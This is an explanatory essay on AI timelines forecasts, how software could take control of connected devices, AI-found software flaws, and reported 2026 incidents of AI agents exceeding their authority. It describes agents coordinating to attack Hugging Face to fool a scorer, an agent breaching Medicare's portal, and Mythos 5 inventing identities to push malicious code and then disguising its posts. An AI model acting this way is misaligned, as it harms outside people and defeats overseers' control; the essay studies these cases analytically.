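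The story contained many numbers, so the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, could check it. SWE-bench Verified, in the first row below, tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. The September 2026 figures come from Todd, and the rest from the AI Futures Project.

| | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
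| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Highest annualised revenue of any AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

In early 2026, the group estimated that its numerical measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By October, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%.

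The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August.

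The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the story. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

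Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. To get a new date, they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and the median arrival of a superhuman researcher in these was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The extrapolations deserve more trust, because the February date relies on simulations that were improbable under a model its makers think was wrong. All these dates could change again if AI caused less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR guessed.

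Before the story was published, the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind it and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, its forecasters wrote that the scenario they had found far-fetched contained many predictions "scarily close to our reality".

### Who has been right so far

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

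Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their revenue had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% in September.

But forecasters have also been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey in which people expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025. It was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

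Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. According to Todd, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI did it in 2026, about 28 years before that date. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the 50% date for all occupations being fully automatable at 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests the answers depended heavily on the wording.

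These surveys are the broadest support for the view that full human-level AI is decades away. They were wrong about mathematics, which counts against that view but doesn't refute it, since a system that can prove theorems may still be unable to run a hospital. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have visible effects on output and employment by now. Naam's argument that the self-improvement loop is still far too weak is another reason to expect a longer wait.

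In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert on a panel expected 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario was the closest match to what had happened. That figure is easy to misread as the probability of the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that AI would end up somewhere between two scenarios might answer 23%, and so might one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose the rapid one.

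Elon Musk's forecasts are harder to score. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that in April 2024 Musk guessed AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. He also said it would be smarter than every human on Earth within five years, presumably meaning everyone combined, since otherwise this would repeat the first forecast. Fortune reported that in January 2026 he expected human-level AI that year and AI more intelligent than all people combined by 2030. His date for AI surpassing everyone combined had hardly changed, but his nearer forecast was now a year later and only for AI that matched human intelligence.

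AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's 2025 forecast as missed. That is fair if "smarter" means better at everything, but the forecast may have come true if the word means scoring higher on written questions from many fields. The site tracks the most attention-grabbing predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by August was correct. Five is too few to say much about AI forecasts in general, and a site that picks attention-grabbing predictions will find more exaggeration than Todd did.

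In late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that in another couple of years it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that people can't make on their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). In mathematics, this happened in about a year, sooner than he had predicted.

### The forecasts still open

Early in 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within months.

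Patel changed his mind mainly because of mathematics. He quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel answers that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company mostly wants to know which method trains a better model. The transformer, for instance, combined ideas that researchers already had, and one of Patel's friends argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. This is a good reason to expect AI to find many improvements, but a weaker reason to expect it to find them quickly, because testing one may take a long training run.

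Mowshowitz accepts that timelines should be shorter but thinks some people have overreacted. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if there were still none at the end of 2028.

These forecasts differ in how easily anyone could show that they were wrong:

| Forecast | Deadline | What would settle it |
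|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (Musk) | end of 2026 | a test of human-level ability, which Musk didn't specify |
| AI better than people at almost everything (Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) | 2027 | comparisons across a wide sample of tasks, with a limit on how many exceptions "almost" allows |
| A superhuman AI researcher, more likely than not (Lifland and colleagues) | end of 2027 | whether a company would give up its human researchers before its AI, which outsiders might not learn |
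| AI that can automate all white-collar work, 35% to 65% likely (Lifland and colleagues) | end of 2027 | trials in a random sample of office jobs |
| AI equal to the best experts in every field (Patel) | 2030 | contests against leading experts in each field |
| AI more intelligent than all people combined (Musk) | 2030 | nothing yet, because nobody has a measure of combined intelligence |

Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. If nobody slows down, he sees a one in three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimates for an actual takeover as 10% within one year and nearly 50% within three years if AI companies don't take proactive steps.

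If these figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply that Christiano sees about a 30% chance that a system able to overthrow a government would lead to a takeover within the year. They also imply that the risk rises over time. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so the risk in each of the last two years would have to be about 25% to reach his three-year figure. Christiano wants companies to stop working on better algorithms now, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

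Christiano considers a year without a takeover 90% likely, so such a year wouldn't show that he was wrong. His estimate of how soon such a system could exist is easier to check, at least for people who can examine the companies' unreleased models. If that system arrived within a year and world output then doubled in a year, the take-off would be fast by his own test, because output would not have doubled over any four-year period beforehand.

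## What software needs in order to control a device

However quickly a superintelligence arrived, it could open a valve or stop a train only by getting a command to a machine that would obey it. For any software to control a connected device, five conditions have to hold:

1. A network path leads from the software to the device.
2. The software has authority over the device, either because somebody granted it or because the software got in through a flaw or a stolen password.
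3. The software has the right information about which commands the device accepts and what each one does.
4. The hardware can physically produce the effect.
5. The software can keep control when the owner unplugs the device, resets it or works it by hand.

The last condition, keeping control, matters less when the harm is quick. Software needs control of a refrigerator full of vaccine only until the vaccine is warm enough to spoil, but to cut off a city's water it has to keep control for days while engineers try to take it back.

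### Where knowledge helps

Knowledge helps most with the third condition. Manuals for many common controllers are public, and a language model may well have learned from them. A manual explains how to set valve 14 to 60% open, but not that valve 14 supplies the hospital. Hayek had this kind of local fact in mind, and software would have to get it from the plant's drawings or infer it from the plant's readings.

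Knowledge can also help a system find a path to a device, such as a maintenance link that the owner has forgotten. But no system can send a signal to a pump that has no connection, although it might persuade an employee to connect it.

Knowledge can help software a great deal in gaining authority over a device, or hardly at all. A system that knows of a flaw in an electronic lock may not need the key. If there is no flaw, it has to guess the key, and a superintelligence can't guess random numbers any better than a person can. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, finding the right one would take more than five billion billion years on average.

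No amount of knowledge changes what a device's hardware can do. A hijacked thermostat can leave a house cold in January, but it can't open the front door. Knowledge also doesn't help much with the fifth condition once a technician is at the machine and ready to switch it off, though the system could use what it knows to delay that moment by hiding its actions or persuading the staff that nothing was wrong.

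### What is connected

The market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, excluding ordinary computers and phones. Enterprise connections made up 45% of the total. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports that the firm expects 39 billion by 2030. At the implied growth rate of about 13% a year, the total should now be nearly 24 billion.

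Many of these machines could do little harm. Transforma Insights (2026), another research firm, expects the largest groups in 2035 to be stock-keeping devices, mostly electronic price labels on shop shelves, and audio-visual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. Building controls, lighting and portable electronics come next. Someone who took over every shelf label could confuse shoppers. The controllers in power stations and waterworks could do far more harm, though they are a tiny part of the total.

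Strangers can't necessarily reach a device just because it is connected. About 4.8 billion devices use mobile or low-power wide-area networks, according to Computer Weekly's *Cellular IoT reached new heights in 2025* (2026). Most others connect through a router or similar equipment in the same building, which usually blocks uninvited connections from outside. But if a camera's owner can watch it from work, the pictures often pass through the manufacturer's server. Anyone who controls that server may be able to reach every camera the company has sold.

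If each of the five conditions held for one device in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold for one device in 100,000, which is still about 211,000 of the 21.1 billion. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the conditions aren't really independent, because a manufacturer careless about passwords is probably careless about other things too. But the arithmetic shows why taking over many devices is much easier than taking over every machine online, the possibility raised in the 2021 press release. Taking over every machine would require all five conditions to hold for every one.

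### Three attacks

In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin at high speed. The plant's control network had no internet connection, but people could carry the program in on memory sticks. It gained authority by exploiting flaws unknown to the makers of the software it attacked, and by using stolen digital certificates that made parts of it look legitimate.

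Stuxnet then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The attack used only harmful speeds that the motors could already reach. Outside analysts estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke. The program spread to about 100,000 computers but did no comparable damage elsewhere, because it acted only where it found the arrangement of equipment used at Natanz. Its makers, whom most experts believe to be the United States and Israel, must have studied that arrangement in detail. Iran eventually discovered the program, replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

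On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier and stolen the logins that staff used to work remotely. These logins let them open circuit breakers through the companies' own control software, so their commands looked the same as an operator's. Some staff watched the cursor move across the screen and couldn't stop it.

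The attackers had also prepared for the fifth condition by disabling equipment that carried commands to the substations and erasing computers, so the companies couldn't switch the power back on from the control room. Instead, staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which was possible because the breakers had manual handles and the companies still had people who knew how to use them. This restored power within about six hours, although the companies had to operate parts of the network manually for much longer.

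Mirai, which appeared in 2016, required far less knowledge. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers that still had their factory password, trying logins from a list of about 60 common ones. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. Its users didn't need to know where a camera was or what it was pointing at, because they wanted only its internet connection. In October they directed traffic from many devices at Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other services hard to reach for much of the day. Restarting a camera removed the program, but the camera could pick it up again within minutes if its password hadn't been changed.

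These cases suggest a trade-off between the physical effect of an attack and the number of targets it reaches. Stuxnet did precise physical damage at one plant after long preparation, the Ukrainian attack disrupted three companies for several hours, and Mirai reached hundreds of thousands of devices but did almost nothing physical with them. One reason is that few people could study a plant well enough to damage it. An AI system that could run thousands of copies might study thousands of plants at once. It would still need information from inside each one, but a shortage of experts would no longer limit how many plants it could attack.

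The cases also show that taking control of devices may require little brilliance. In Ukraine the attackers used real logins, and Mirai used passwords that anyone could look up. Both ways in would remain even if software companies fixed every flaw in their code.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI has changed the second condition more than any other. VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A rival count stood at 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks people using AI to search for flaws account for most of what the company is seeing.

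Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed steady. At a steady share, twice as many flaws means attackers exploit twice as many, or roughly 1,400 instead of 700. Even a small share of flaws can affect many devices, because one flaw in a popular router can expose millions of homes.

Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, so they must define exploitation more narrowly. They counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace, the yearly total would rise by about two-thirds. As of July, about 1% of the flaws that AI found had been exploited, and a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But attackers may need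 time to catch up with so many new flaws.

Wilson (2026) reports in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that a single software update can now fix as many as 1,000 flaws. Wilson warns against judging security by such numbers, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Large software companies have paid engineers and can send fixes to customers automatically, but much of the software inside connected devices comes from open-source projects, which anyone can use and which a few volunteers may maintain.

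Anthropic's figures show how hard it is for those projects to keep up. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
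| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

(More than 3,000 of the reports went directly to maintainers and may contain false alarms, so the stages don't form a simple sequence.)

Only about one in eight of the reported flaws has a patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes even lower, at 217, and calls the result a staggering failure. In the two months to November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its public ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed.

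KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries the ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which gives it a reason to draw attention to its own count.

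Many of the unfixed findings are probably harmless. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports about it, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. AI has made flaws easier to find, but people still have to check each report to identify the dangerous ones, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace.

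### Codes

Authority also depends on cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. When a manufacturer sends new software to a car, it attaches a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. The car rejects any software whose signature is wrong. Someone who could forge signatures could make a harmful update look genuine, even if the car's own software had no flaws.

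In July 2026 Anthropic reported two advances that its researchers had made with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The other was a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but it worked only when AES scrambled the data in fewer rounds than usual. Neither result affected a system in use.

In a more serious announcement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always been there because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods.

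The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that the best sign of readiness is now the ability to replace one algorithm with another.

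The calculation of billions of billions of years assumes that there is no faster method than guessing. The announcement matters for the claim about AI because it shows that AI systems can sometimes reason their way to faster methods that specialists had missed. But the companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone could use the weaknesses to forge a command to a device.

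Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing new ones. Algorithms that survive AI's attempts to break them will deserve more trust. Green's argument would not hold if AI could solve all the hard mathematical problems that such codes depend on. It also assumes that the owner of a device can replace its old code with a new one.

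### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders have some advantages. A company can search its full source code for flaws before selling the product, using as much computing power as it can afford. When it repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected, even if an attacker later finds the same flaw. In August 2026 more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

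How much this helps depends on how close the defenders come to finding everything. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker finds 10 of them at random:

| Flaws already fixed | Chance that the attacker has at least one that works |
|---|---|
| 50 | over 99.9% |
| 90 | 67% |
| 99 | 10% |
| 100 | 0% |

Most of the protection comes from fixing the last ten flaws, and fixing the first half protects almost no one. If AI helps defenders fix nearly all the flaws, they could end up much safer than they were before AI. Until then, attackers with the same tools may do better than ever. The table also leaves out new flaws, although people and AI systems are writing more code than ever.

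A fix protects only the customers who install it, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix. In one case they described, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within a week. A hospital that installs updates once a month would wait about two weeks on average to install a fix.

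The same open letter warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by people using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. Some signatories sell AI or security services, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. But they could also cite recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into another company.

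Defenders' advantages are weakest with old industrial equipment. A controller in a waterworks may be twenty years old, made by a company that no longer exists, and impossible to update without stopping the plant. Some industrial devices carry out any properly written command without checking who sent it, because their designers assumed that only trusted people would be on the network. AI can find the flaws in such machines, but only attackers benefit if nobody can fix them.

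Buying new equipment doesn't always solve this. The NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). If a manufacturer permanently builds one method of checking signatures into a chip, the chip will keep using that method even after someone has broken it.

Owners who can't repair a device can still address the other conditions by removing the network path or putting the device behind newer equipment that allows only a few harmless commands. That equipment can have flaws too. In Google's figures, 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited were in security products and other devices at the edge of a network. Physically disconnecting the device is more reliable, and some very old equipment was never connected.

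### When owners hand over authority

A device's owner can give an AI system the password, so the system doesn't have to break in. Someone who asks a home assistant to manage the heating, lights and locks gives it the network path, the authority and a description of every command, which meets the first three conditions. The system is then limited only by what the hardware can do and by the owner's ability to take back control.

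*Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* (Salivio, 2026) reports that companies are also moving beyond connecting and monitoring their machines, towards operations that run more autonomously across several sites. Autonomy is useful when a person would be too slow to approve every command. For example, software that balances supply and demand on a power grid may have to respond within a second. A person can approve a policy in advance, such as how far the software may discharge a battery, but then has to trust the software to apply it.

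Many small grants of authority can add up to a large one. Suppose a million households each let the same company manage a home battery that can supply 5 kilowatts. One battery is too small to matter to the grid, but together they give the company control of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. If the company lets an AI system send the commands, a single mistaken instruction could switch off all the batteries at once. Carmakers that can update a whole fleet of cars remotely have similar authority.

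Robots can weaken the first condition as well. A lathe with no network connection is safe from remote commands, but a robot with hands can walk up to it and press the start button, turn a mechanical key or plug in a cable. As of 2026, few workplaces have robots that can do all of this reliably. If such robots become common, "connected device" will have to include any device a connected robot can reach.

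Giving authority to an AI system can also accidentally give it to strangers. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for AI assistants to operate other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around it. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the researchers named publicly, but many of the others still had no fix. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. But an attacker who exploited a flaw like these might be able to use some of the logins an owner meant only for the assistant.

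Some AI agents have gone beyond what their owners allowed, but delegation can weaken human control even if every system does exactly as it is told. A power company that leaves switching to software for ten years may stop training people to do it. The breakers would still have manual handles, but the staff who knew which one to pull first would have retired. The company could legally switch the software off at any time, but it would then face a blackout.

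### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of ordinary decisions, even if no AI system seized power and no single advance transformed the world.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions currently need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some leverage, because a government that ignores them may face strikes or an army that refuses its orders. If AI systems do more of the work, institutions need people less and that leverage shrinks. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. For example, companies that depend on AI and employ hardly anyone might use their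 profits to lobby against laws that would protect people's influence.

In this scenario the fifth condition holds even though the AI systems don't resist being turned off, because the consequences of turning them off would be too severe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their power. That assumption needs defending, because the people losing power would include voters, judges and the workers who build data centres, and they would have years to object. A recession or a serious accident could also interrupt the process. A slow change gives people more chances to stop it than a sudden takeover would.

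Another objection is that obedient AI systems would help their owners notice the danger and prevent it. They might, but owners who notice the danger may still be unable to prevent it. A shipping company could understand that it was becoming dependent on its software and still automate, because a rival that had already automated was charging less. Each company would be acting sensibly, and none could solve the problem alone. This is why Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation and international coordination as well as research.

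The scenario is plausible but hard to test, because influence has no agreed measure and could decline for years before anyone was sure. Testing is easier for connected devices. A grid operator or a hospital can switch off its AI software for a day, under safe conditions, and see whether staff can still do the work. If they can't, the organisation has already lost some of its control, regardless of who is in charge under its contracts.

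## Whether AI systems keep to the authority they are given

A system with the ability to take control of connected devices won't necessarily do so. Most adults could steal from a shop, but few do. What a system does also depends on its disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance.

Ability is easier to test, because a researcher can set a task and see whether the system completes it. To test disposition, the researcher has to give the system an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it takes it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as a significantly harder scientific problem. (AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation within the British government.)

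We can't tell from a system's capabilities whether it will keep to the authority it is given. In July 2026 UK AISI reported how often various models tried to cheat in its hacking tests. All of them sometimes did, but more capable models didn't clearly do so more or less often. AISI concluded that cheating depends a good deal on how a developer trains the model, not just on what the model can do.

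Even a rare disposition matters if a system is busy enough. If an agent oversteps its authority in one task out of 10,000, and a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, the company will have about 100 cases a day. (Both figures are invented.)

### Why a harmless goal might lead to harm

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. It could do this without disliking people, because it can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win.

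Bostrom called the general idea *instrumental convergence*: systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. The argument goes like this:

1. The system has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more money, computing power and access.
3. The system therefore has a reason to secure these things, even if nobody mentioned them.
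4. People may object and try to stop it, so it also has a reason to hide what it is doing or to get out of their reach.
5. If it is able to do this, and nothing else in its goals weighs against it, it will.

The second step is more convincing for some goals than for others. An agent that has to book one flight can finish in a few minutes and wouldn't benefit from owning a power station. An agent that has to keep a greenhouse at 21 degrees indefinitely would benefit from controlling the backup generator and from making sure that nobody switches the agent off.

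Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They assume a world with a finite number of states and an agent that knows exactly how its actions lead from one state to another. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and the agent always chooses the best plan for its goal. They also assume a kind of symmetry, in which one of two choices leaves open a copy of every option the other does, plus others. Under these assumptions, the choice that leaves more options open is better for most goals.

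Suppose an agent is rewarded only for the state in which it ends up. It ends up in the "off" state if it lets someone switch it off, and it can reach any of nine other states if it stays on. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten states, only a tenth give "off" the highest reward. In the other 90%, the agent's best plan is to avoid being switched off. With 99 other states, the figure is 99%.

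These percentages are shares of possible goals, not of AI systems, and no company picks its system's goals at random. If training reliably made "off" the best state whenever someone asked the agent to stop, the agent would stop, however many other states it could reach. The theorem doesn't show how often training achieves this.

The conclusion also depends on which behaviour one asks about. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that a rational agent with random goals would tend to make choices that preserve its goals, leave less to chance and give it more choices later. But he found no general bias towards acquiring resources, the part of Bostrom's list that matters most for connected devices.

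Supporters can reply that developers don't fully control what a system learns to pursue. Where training leaves a system's goals unsettled, something like a randomly chosen goal may be the best guess. That is a good reason to take care, but it doesn't establish how likely a system is to exceed its authority.

Another objection is that trained systems may not pursue fixed goals at all. Turner himself made this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, but this doesn't necessarily make reward the system's goal. A language model may be closer to a large collection of habits, with different ones active in different situations.

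This weakens the argument that a system would scheme for years. It weakens the argument about agents less, because companies train them to keep going until a long task is done, and an agent can have a reason to use somebody else's login to finish a task even if it has no permanent goal. A system may also have reasons to accept being switched off, for instance if it is unsure what people want, as in a mathematical model called the off-switch game.

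The argument shows that a capable system with an open-ended goal could have a reason to exceed its authority. Until 2026, there was very little evidence from outside the laboratory about whether real systems do so.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of its agents' hacking skills, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code to prove it. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises can't be solved in the specified way.

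OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. They reached private code and database records before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI wasn't aware that the attack was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

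*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the exercises. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and this interest seemed to be the main motive for about 60.

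Hundreds of the agents attacked a real company to get around a check of those records, but OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records. The agents could have had full marks by handing in the codes.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from an account the agents had broken into, because that would be social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

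The incident partly fits the theory of instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the 100 agents also showed an interest in shared infrastructure or logins, which are useful for almost any purpose. But the theory predicts that agents will protect themselves, and some instead gave up their own chance of passing, or risked ending their own run, to get information for the others. A defender of the theory could say that it applies to the group, which used its members as resources. That may be right, but if self-protection and self-sacrifice both count as support, the incident can't test that prediction.

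The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings for OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details from their report. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

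There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the attacking agents had been copies of the same model. The researchers didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

They explain that the impossible exercises led agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and that large budgets then let some of them work for days. One OpenAI researcher added that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from strangers as instructions. The other 95% of the attackers were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

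There had been earlier signs of this. Agents had been leaving each other messages in training since May, according to OpenAI, and on 4 July their activity had caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, made repairs and resumed testing three days later.

### A health portal and a software project

A month earlier, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The government didn't learn of the breach until September, so for more than two months the people responsible for the portal had no reason to check what the agent had accessed or to change any login it might have used.

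AISI had its own incident in late July while testing seven models on a hacking exercise. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to see the most the models could do.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

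In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to help others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

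UK AISI found that the behaviour caused no harm in the outside world, but it says several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

AISI puts most of the behaviour down to persistence. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve without going outside it. No one had told the agents to leave real people alone. This can't be the full explanation, because in other runs the agent had all it needed to solve the exercise properly and still went outside it.

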